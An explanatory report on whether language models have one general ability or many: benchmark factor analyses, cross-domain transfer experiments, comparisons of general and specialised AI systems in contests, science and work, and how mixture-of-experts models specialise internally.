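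### How much do benchmark scores have in common?

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 benchmarks. According to Krakauer, they found that one factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40–60% in typical tests of people. They described it as achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little evidence of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

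*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a similar result in a more recent sample of 156 models, using ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and all ten benchmarks were closely related to it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a maths test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another maths test.

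Because benchmarks agree so well, Epoch AI combines them into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the basic formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

A model whose capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. If α(C − D) is 2, it should score 88%, and if it is −2, 12%. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The formula predicts models' scores well using one capability per model, and it would predict them badly if models had many unrelated abilities.

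Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index even if it is excellent in its own field. The index also has separate versions for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 for maths and 155 overall is better at maths than its overall score suggests. These versions can't show whether models have improved faster at maths than at software engineering over the years, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

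### What does one factor leave out?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the scores behind the index. The first component captured only about half the variance, compared with the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found. The difference may be because Epoch AI's benchmarks are more varied and include tests of video understanding and computer use.

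The second component was much weaker and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were relatively good at long computer tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. The top five were all Anthropic's Claude models, so Epoch AI jokingly named the component "Claudiness". The bottom five, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. The component seems to reflect what each company had chosen to work on at the time.

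In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed how more than 4,000 openly available models answered individual questions on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures for the models' abilities, from a single ability to an unrelated one for each benchmark, and preferred a structure with a strong general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Larger models reliably scored higher on the general factor. The instruction-following factor did not rise reliably with size and depended mostly on how developers had tuned the model. Some of the tuning that improved instruction-following was associated with worse results on a test of informal reasoning.

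Many of the models in this sample are modified copies of a few originals, so it contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Hardy and colleagues adjust for this in part of their analysis. They also found that some structures fitted almost as well when they assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures.

The number of factors can also depend on how researchers scale the scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 sets of difficult problems. With ordinary percentages, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared. Kearns then stretched the scale near the top, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counted for much more than a rise from 50% to 55%. The analysis now gave two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. Kearns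 also included model size in the analysis and emphasises that change, but rescaling alone gave almost the same split. Both scales are reasonable, so researchers can't simply count factors to find out how many abilities a model has.

### Has the common factor weakened?

Krakauer tracked the first component over time on four benchmarks of general knowledge, maths and programming. It accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 80% among those from the next six months. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then appeared, and the figure fell to 64%. He argues that models had begun to specialise.

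The 92% figure comes from eight models and the 64% figure from only four. As a check, Krakauer repeatedly shuffled the scores of seven models, which removed any real relationship between the benchmarks, and the first component still reached 64% about one time in 20. With four models, chance would produce a figure that high more often. The 64% is therefore weak evidence of any common factor, and even weaker evidence that the factor has declined.

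His other comparison is better. On five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% in the first period to 77% in the second, with seven models in each. Chance is very unlikely to produce a common factor as strong as either of these, but seven models are too few to be confident about the size of the drop. Specialisation could explain the drop, but so could most models scoring close to 100% on a benchmark, because the remaining differences are then largely noise, which lowers correlations.

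Krakauer also subtracted the common factor and examined what remained. Most of the leftover correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that improving one ability weakens others. However, the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If a student scores 70 and 90 on two tests, one score is 10 points below the student's average and the other must be 10 points above it. With five benchmarks that contribute about equally to the common factor, the leftover correlations will average roughly −0.25 even if no ability harms another.

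After the subtraction, competition maths was still positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. This suggests some narrower abilities beneath the common factor, although Krakauer's test found no significant second factor.

### What happens when people take the same tests?

These factors describe how models differ from each other and may not describe how models differ from people. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in the first ARC-AGI test but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can rank people and these models correctly on both tests.

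Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In the first, the model must find the missing piece of a pattern. In the second, it must search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening empty ones, and in the third, it must sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Models' average scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. But scores on the picture version of the pattern test correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average, which hints at a separate ability for abstract visual reasoning, though ten models are too few to be sure.

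People and models also failed in different ways. In the box search, people mainly had trouble remembering where they had looked, and did almost perfectly once they could see a record of their moves. The models always had this record, but several did very badly when the boxes appeared only as images. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with images alone and 0.99 with images plus a text description that contained no new information.

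A September 2026 analysis extended the Epoch index from one ability to four and placed nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, on the same scales.

| Ability | Typical tests | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles, such as ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science and difficult maths | Above every group |
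| Agentic capabilities | Freelance projects and long programming tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | Tests that models had largely mastered by 2024 | Unknown, because nobody has tested the newest models |

The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did, but its labels for those abilities need careful interpretation. On one chemistry test, people with a relevant PhD scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. Recalling facts from a whole field helps on a test like this, but few chemists need to do that, so the result doesn't show that models are better than chemists at doing science.

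The data are also very sparse. Only 6% of the table of scores is filled, and a typical model or human group has about six results. With so little data, repeated runs of the analysis found different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that new models usually improve on older ones from the same family.

Even then, four of the ten runs settled on a different solution, with the same four abilities but the human groups in different places. In those runs, the best models were still worse than average people at abstract puzzles but close to overtaking every human group at long practical tasks. The scores also stop in August 2026. Models released since then have done far better on ARC-AGI-3, so the experts' lead on puzzles may have shrunk.

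### Why might separate abilities look like one?

The simplest reason that scores in different subjects correlate is that newer models are better at almost everything. Suppose that maths and programming need completely separate work, and companies do both. Over three years, the average score in each subject rises from 20 to 50 to 80. Four models come out each year, one for each combination of scoring 5 points above or below that year's average in the two subjects. The correlation between the subjects is zero within any one year, but 0.96 across all 12 models.

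Krakauer checked for this by removing the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so improvement over time explains only a small part of that share. However, models released in the same month still differ in size and budget. Kearns removed the effect of model size instead, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. That is a larger drop, but it still leaves much of the correlation unexplained.

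Shared training data could explain some of the rest. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and a company that improves its collection may add better examples of both maths and programming. Companies also know which benchmarks their customers look at and can train for all of them. Epoch AI accepts that its index may overrate models whose developers do this.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests another possible cause, which is that one ability dominates language models' scores because the models all begin by learning to predict internet text. If so, the common factor would reflect something real inside the models. But we can't tell from scores alone whether this explanation or one of the others is correct.

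### The "deep" and "contingent" worlds

Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does not improve the others. Customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one.

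Benchmark scores would look much the same whether a model had one general ability or many separate ones. The history of AI includes both specialised and broadly capable systems. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned from largely unsorted web text and beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Epoch AI considers Claudiness a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a side effect. Companies' spending may be stronger evidence. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments. These are simulated settings, such as a mock office, in which a model learns by trial and error. Companies would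 have less reason to buy environments for many industries if training in one improved performance in all of them. But they might still buy them if training in each one helped with several others.

The effect of model size fits the deep world better. If a larger network learns more from the same text, it can improve at maths, law and translation without separate work on each. But larger models are usually trained on more data too, so the effects of size and data are hard to separate.

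Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results match their general capability. But outsiders don't know what companies have trained their models on, so they can't tell what is unusual. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by training a model themselves on one subject and measuring how its performance on other subjects changes.

### Does training in one subject improve others?

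Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Domains Interact* with a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train separate copies on 5,000 problems in maths, science, logic or puzzles. They then tested every copy on all four subjects. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
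|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

In a deep world, the gains within each column would be similar. That is roughly true for maths, but logic and puzzle scores each rose much more from training on that same subject than from training on any other.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's maths improved so easily because it had already seen a lot of maths, and any training in reasoning helped it use what it knew. *Reasoning Gym* (2025) also reports that practice on algorithmic tasks improved algebra and geometry. If Yang and colleagues are right, the maths gains reflect the model's earlier training more than a general ability to reason.

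Some of the science gains may have come simply from learning to answer in the required form. The science test, GPQA, offers four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The model started at around 10%, which suggests it often failed to give a usable answer. Training on maths or logic raised its score only to 20–22%, still below the score expected from guessing.

Training in one subject could also harm another. A copy trained on science scored 38% on the science test, but only 25% after further training on maths. A copy trained on maths first and science second scored 41%. Mixing maths, science and logic from the start avoided most of the damage. The mixed copy scored 80% in maths, 40% in science and 95% in logic, compared with 83%, 38% and 88% for copies trained only on the subject tested.

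*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) provides better evidence of transfer. The task was to predict how a computer environment would respond to an action, such as what a terminal would print after a command. Training on terminals alone raised the terminal score by 14.2 points, and also raised scores for software engineering by 11.5, web search by 11.8 and the use of other software tools by 5.0. The paper attributes this to general knowledge of how environments behave. But the model had no earlier training in making such predictions, and the gains in all four areas appeared within ten training steps, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what the task required.

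A skill can also transfer without any new knowledge of the subject. In the 2026 paper *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, researchers trained a model to solve maths problems with help from a teacher's comments. It became better at using comments to fix computer programs, but did no better when it had only one attempt. The model seems to have learned how to use feedback, which is useful in many subjects, but little about programming itself.

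Other experiments found less transfer. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu et al., 2026) compared many openly available models before and after reinforcement learning, and trained some models on single subjects. The gains carried over inconsistently to other subjects, and could vanish in those that needed a different kind of reasoning. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) tested whether models change a conclusion when someone withdraws the evidence for it. Training made models better at this in the subject they practised, but improvements in other subjects varied with the model, the subject practised and the subject tested.

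Training seems to help a model more on tasks that are similar to the ones it trained on. Surge AI, which sells training environments, trained a larger model on office work such as editing spreadsheets and managing calendars. The model gained 17.3 points on new tasks from the same collection. On three outside benchmarks that also involved using software tools, it gained 9.6, 5.3 and 3.5 points.

Abilities appear to partly overlap, and training helps most with tasks that need similar skills or draw on something the model has already learned. Practice with terminals helped a model predict the results of web searches, which would not happen in a fully contingent world. But training in logic helped with puzzles much less than it would have in a fully deep world. The experiments mostly used small or medium-sized models and short periods of extra training, so transfer may be stronger in the largest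 models.

A model could become very broad whether it has one general ability or many separate ones. If most abilities need their own training, developers can keep adding them for as long as they can afford the data and computing power, and Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle. But a model built this way might do much worse at a job its developers had not thought of than at the many it was trained to do well.

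## Do general models beat specialised ones?

General models now match or beat specialised systems at many tasks that involve language, mathematics or code. Specialised programs are still the usual choice for predicting protein structures, forecasting the weather and playing chess. A specialised system should have the advantage when resources are equal, but general models usually get far more because their developers can spread the cost over many uses.

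### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that AI should embrace specialisation, first because resources are finite. Given the same data and computing power, a system that devotes them all to one task should do it better than a system that divides them among many.

Their second reason is negative transfer, where training on one task makes a system worse at another. A neural network learns through many small changes to its internal settings, and a change that reduces errors on one task can increase them on another. One example is the small model whose science score fell after further training in maths. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can also help if the tasks share an underlying structure.

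One argument for specialised models is an analogy with ecology. A species that can live in many environments has some traits suited to each, but never the ideal combination for any one of them, so specialists tend to outcompete it in their own environments. Markets similarly remove products that are worse than their rivals at what customers want. However, generalists such as rats and crows do very well, and a software company can share what its model learns across millions of copies, which a species can't do.

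Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that the AI we use to predict how proteins fold should not also fold our laundry. Working out the three-dimensional shape of a long chain of molecules has little in common with handling clothes. They expect a system that does both to be worse at predicting protein shapes than a specialist, unless it develops specialised parts inside. This exception makes their prediction hard to refute, because they could attribute any general model's success to internal specialisation.

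The argument from finite resources also assumes that a general model gets no more training than each specialist. Suppose developers have 100 units of training for each of ten jobs. They could train ten specialists on 100 units each, or one general model on all 1,000. If the jobs have nothing in common, the general model gets only 100 useful units per job. But if half of its training is useful for every job, each job benefits from 500 shared units and 50 of its own, or 550 in total. A shared unit may help less than one designed for a single job, but in this example the specialist would do better only if the shared unit helped less than a tenth as much.

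### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers kept building their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helped at first. But as computing power got cheaper, simpler methods that could use more of it, through search and learning, eventually did better. In chess, for example, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs that relied on human ideas about good play.

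Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton, but argue that focusing on a subject still helps even when engineers need less knowledge of it. As computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, shows that a general learning method can produce specialised systems. DeepMind used the same method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. But it trained a separate network for each game, so the network that played chess couldn't play Go.

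Sutton's lesson therefore doesn't show whether one broad model will beat many narrow ones. Results from specialised and general models on the same problems are better evidence.

### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares general and specialised systems on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI gave o1, a general reasoning model, extra training in programming to create o1-ioi. Engineers then designed a contest strategy for it. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, and ranked the groups to choose up to 50 programs to submit.

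OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI simply submitted the 50 that took the most computation. The table also gives ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score (out of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | – |
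| o1-ioi with its contest strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

Specialising OpenAI's o1 model for competitive programming raised its rating by 541 points, but the general model o3 scored another 510 points higher. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the specialised version, o1-ioi, reached the score of about 360 needed for a gold medal only when OpenAI let it submit 10,000 programs per problem. During training, o3 learned useful strategies on its own, such as writing a slow but reliable program to check the answers of a faster one.

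This fits Sutton's lesson well, because learning replaced a strategy that engineers had designed by hand. It is weaker evidence that general models beat specialised ones, because o3 was trained with much more computation than o1, and a specialist built from o3 might have beaten o3.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA researchers specialised one of the company's general models by training it on worked solutions to contest problems. The resulting system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the IOI 2026 problems, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The run was unofficial, but it followed the contest's limits on time, submissions and internet access. It used up to 760 of NVIDIA's AI chips.

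A general model, GLM-5.2, had written the worked solutions used to train the specialist. With one attempt at each IOI 2025 problem, it scored 66.0%, compared with 59.4% for the specialist. The researchers then compressed the specialist for the live contest, which lowered that score to 52.8% but made the model 3.7 times faster. Speed mattered because their strategy was to have it write up to 1,800 programs per problem and use the scores of early submissions to improve later ones. They didn't try this strategy with GLM-5.2, so a general model might have done even better.

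Specialised training helped NVIDIA's small model more than its far larger one. It raised the small model's single-attempt score from 21.7% to 48.5%, slightly above the 45.5% that the larger model scored without such training. The larger model improved only to 50.7%, though it also received less of the training. Specialisation may therefore be most useful for making a small model good at one thing.

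### Olympiad mathematics

General models replaced specialised systems over two years at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where school students attempt six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialised systems that together scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, and AlphaProof searched for proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

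A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35, working in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that the model had extra training in proving theorems, a collection of good solutions to consult, and hints about olympiad problems. The models tested in *MathArena* (2025) scored below 40% on the same problems, which suggests that this specialised preparation, or additional computing power, made a large difference.

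In 2026, the maths Olympiad became too easy to separate the best AI systems. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, also called RedNote, got full marks. Huawei also announced a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. An American investor gave the problems to general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and to a system from Axiom Math, a start-up that specialises in mathematics. All four got the full 42 marks, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

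General models can also be cheap. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a test in which DeepSeek V4 Flash, a freely available general model, scored 30 points on IMO problems, one more than it needed for gold. The run cost 12 cents. A run with the stronger Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much.

Writing proofs in Lean should favour specialists more, because a single mistake in the code makes a proof fail. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on 60 olympiad-style problems, half basic and half advanced. LEAP is a program that helps a general model write proofs. It divides a theorem into smaller statements, has Lean check each attempt, returns any error messages to the model, and saves proved statements for reuse.

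| System | Type | Basic problems solved | Advanced problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 128 attempts | Specialised model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 attempts | General model | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Aristotle | System with specialised proving parts | 76.7% | 20.0% |
| LEAP with Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model in a proof-writing program | 83.3% | 56.7% |

In a separate test, Kung and colleagues gave each model one attempt at a proof and up to 20 chances to correct it using Lean's error messages. Gemini solved 36.6% of the basic problems this way, more than it had with 128 independent attempts. Goedel-Prover solved only 6.6%. Its narrow training had taught it to write proofs but not to use feedback well, a skill that general models practise in many subjects.

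LEAP is itself specialised, though, because its designers built it for proofs. Kung and colleagues also accept that a general model might do even better with a specialised prover to write individual steps. Specialised systems remain competitive in some contests. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that its prover solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, a difficult university contest, eight of them within the exam time. LEAP also solved all 12, and its total running time was shorter, but the two systems used different models and set-ups.

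### Research mathematics in 2026

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how AI progressed from contests to famous open problems within months. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. In September, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for flowing fluids, and in October it released 706 significant results at once.

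On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns a function used to estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs accepted every step.

Claude, a general-purpose model, found the proof with the mathematician Alpöge. Lean, a proof-checking program, then verified it, which made the result trustworthy. This solved the most famous problem in mathematics without using a model that could only do maths.

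Claude is also strong at maths without an expert to guide it. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest group of problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.5, had scored below 10% at the start of the year. Epoch AI ran the test with its standard set-up.

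These results are strong evidence that a model doesn't have to give up breadth to excel at mathematics, but they may not extend to every subject. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can reward a model for correct proofs millions of times without paying anyone to mark them. Williams says models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Proteins, weather, chess and robots

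Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. Its 2021 version predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. It relies on evidence from evolution: if two parts of a protein tend to change together from species to species, they probably touch in the folded shape. A model that learns mainly from ordinary text sees little of this evidence.

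AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, as well as proteins. Google DeepMind found it more accurate than many specialised programs at their own tasks, such as predicting how a drug attaches to a protein. Greater breadth seems to have helped, probably because similar physical forces act on all of these molecules. Adding an unrelated task, such as doing laundry, would not help in this way.

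Weather forecasting has also moved from specialised models towards more general ones. GraphCast, a specialised Google DeepMind model from 2023, was trained on about 40 years of weather records. It could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, while conventional forecasts need a supercomputer. In 2025, Microsoft researchers described Aurora, which was trained on many kinds of weather and climate data. After further training, it could also forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms, often more accurately than the systems forecasters already used for each.

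AlphaFold 3 and Aurora are more specialised than a chatbot but broader than many of the programs they beat. For some tasks, the best training may cover a whole field without covering everything.

In chess, specialised engines are far more efficient than general models. Stockfish, a free engine, examines millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer and plays far better than any person. When o3 won a chess tournament for general language models in August 2025, Magnus Carlsen, whose own rating was above 2800, estimated o3's at about 1200, the level of a casual club player. General models have improved since then, but choosing a move by reasoning about the position in words is slow and takes a lot of computation.

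Robot control tests negative transfer more directly. In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled data from 22 kinds of robot. Where a laboratory had little data, a model trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the laboratory's own method. Where there was plenty of data for one robot, the same model did no better than one trained on that robot alone. A much larger model, which had already learned from text and images, beat both. It had enough capacity to benefit from the broader data as well as the specialised data.

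### Ordinary work

Most paid work has no specialised AI system to compare with a general model, so researchers compare general models with human professionals. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best system at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

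A narrow program could never score well on such a test. A system that designed perfect logos would score 5% if logos made up 5% of the projects. The general model's advantage is that a customer can give it almost any project, though professionals still do better on most of them.

General models may be weaker at open-ended research, where they might settle for their first idea or miss the most important findings. A specialised model wouldn't necessarily do better. Choosing a good research question takes wide knowledge, and a computer can't check the choice as it can check a proof, so developers would lack clear feedback for training a specialised model too.

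### What decides the winner

Generality helps a model most when a task has a lot in common with others. Proving a theorem uses language, planning and the ability to learn from mistakes, all of which a model can develop on other tasks. Predicting a protein's shape uses much less of what a chatbot has learned.

The amount of data also matters. A laboratory with a few hundred examples benefits from what a general model has already learned, as the robot experiments show, but millions of good examples can teach a specialised model most of what it needs.

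The form of the data can give specialised models another advantage. A weather model takes in temperatures, winds and pressures from across the globe and produces new values for the same places. A language model would have to handle millions of these numbers as text, which would be slow and wasteful. A general model could have separate parts for reading and producing weather data, but its developers would have to decide that those parts were worth building.

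A specialised model can be the better choice on cost even when a general model performs better. Suppose a bank checks card payments for fraud. A general model costs 11 cents per check, while a small specialised model costs $2 million to build and then 1 cent per check. The specialised model saves 10 cents per check, so it pays for itself after 20 million checks. A large bank might run that many in days, but a small business would never run enough to recover the cost.

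A general model can also use a specialist without replacing it. If a chatbot runs Stockfish and reports the engine's move, the chatbot has not become a great chess player. One way to tell the difference is to remove the tool and see how much worse the answers become. Gemini passed this test at the 2025 IMO, where it solved problems without AlphaProof or AlphaGeometry.

A general model can be useful without being the best at everything, provided that it can choose the right specialist, such as AlphaFold, and recognise a bad answer. Someone who only wants a good chess move or an accurate protein structure may not care which system produced it. But a general model that calls AlphaFold gives no evidence that one network can learn both to predict protein structures and to do laundry.

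## Is a single large model already a set of specialists inside?

A single large model is, to some extent, a set of specialists. Large language models contain parts that matter much more for some tasks than for others, and many models include sub-networks that engineers call "experts". But few of these experts match a subject such as law or biology, none can do a task alone, and the models also contain parts that serve many different tasks.

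### How a mixture of experts works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and dozens of layers then adjust the list based on the surrounding text. In an ordinary model, every token goes through all of every layer, whereas in a mixture of experts, part of each layer consists of many parallel sub-networks (the experts), and each token goes through only a few of them.

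Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out the steps for a token x at one layer:

1. A small component called the router multiplies x by a table of learned numbers, which gives each expert i a score hᵢ.
2. The router turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using gᵢ = e^(hᵢ) / Σ e^(hⱼ), where the sum covers all the experts.
3. It selects the k experts with the highest weights.
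4. Each selected expert Eᵢ processes x, and the layer adds up the results according to their weights:

y = Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(x)

where this sum covers only the selected experts.

For example, if four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, their weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, the output is 0.64 × E₁(x) + 0.24 × E₂(x), and the model does not run the other two experts. Some models rescale the selected weights so they add up to 1.

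The main benefit is efficiency. According to Sebastian Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or about 3%, for each token.

The router selects experts separately for every token at every layer. OLMoE, a small open model, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses eight at a time, so one layer can combine them in more than four billion ways. Developers train the router and the experts together to predict text, without assigning subjects to the experts. They often add a penalty for uneven use, because the router otherwise tends to send almost every token to a few experts.

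### What do the experts specialise in?

Some researchers have reported that the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialise by subject, such as medicine or law, but others have found that they respond mainly to particular tokens or to syntax. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) places the 2024 report on Mixtral, a well-known early mixture-of-experts model, in the second group.

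A few experts are also used heavily whatever the subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, gave three models exam questions from nine areas, including maths, biology and law. In each layer they examined closely, two to five experts out of 64 or 128 formed a "standing committee" that ranked high in nearly every area and received 30% to 70% of the router's total weight. These experts handled words such as "which", "suppose" and "the", while technical terms went to a changing range of other experts.

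Switching off the committee of experts in a single layer of one model cut its correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model had largely stopped working, and it often gave no answer. But the researchers didn't switch off the same number of other experts for comparison. They also generally recorded the router's choices at the last token of each question, which may be much the same in every subject. If so, the method exaggerates how much the subjects' experts overlap.

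The router chooses experts only by multiplying a token's numbers by a table, and it has no list of subjects. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that tokens with similar numbers must therefore get similar experts. They tested this with the word "apple" in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In the first layer, the word went to many of the same experts whether the text was about daily life or computer code. The overlap was smaller in later layers, where a token's numbers depend more on its context.

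Experts do specialise, but often in very narrow tasks. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe what each expert does, based on the passages where that expert was most active, and then tested the descriptions on new passages. One expert specialised in closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics.

Lasy and colleagues found that a single expert has many jobs with little in common. They used another network to break the activity of gpt-oss-20b into "features", which are patterns that each tend to match one recognisable concept. For each expert in one late layer, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. On average, these 20 features covered 11.3 of about 50 topics. An expert in a single topic would cover one, and a random set of features would cover about 16.6. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated topics can share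 an expert because they rarely come up together, so they seldom interfere.

Specialisation by subject is clearer among neurons, the simple units inside each expert. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons in six models by how much they contributed when the model read text from areas such as medicine, maths and code. They compared the top 6.25% of neurons for different texts. Two samples from the same area shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different areas shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

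The neurons for one subject were spread over several experts, which also held neurons for other subjects. This helps explain why some researchers found patterns by subject in the router's choices and others didn't. Multiple-choice and open-ended material of the same kind shared only about 35% of their top neurons, so some of what looks like knowledge of a subject may be familiarity with a format.

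These experts are therefore not specialists in the ordinary sense, like a tax lawyer who knows one field and can advise a client alone. Each expert handles fragments of many fields, and its output is a list of numbers that is useless without the rest of the network.

### Specialised parts in ordinary networks

Ordinary models have no router, but they also develop specialised parts. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) looked for these parts with a method from neuroscience. They compared each model's activity on 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then picked out the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the sentences. They asked five models to continue "The quick brown fox". All five produced gibberish with these units switched off, but four still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" with a random 1% switched off instead.

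The same method found units specialised for reasoning or for understanding other people in only a few of the ten models tested. It also couldn't show whether reasoning survives the loss of language, as it can in people after a stroke, because the damaged models failed any task given in words.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making smaller changes. They gave six large models 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons that most affected which answer the model gave.

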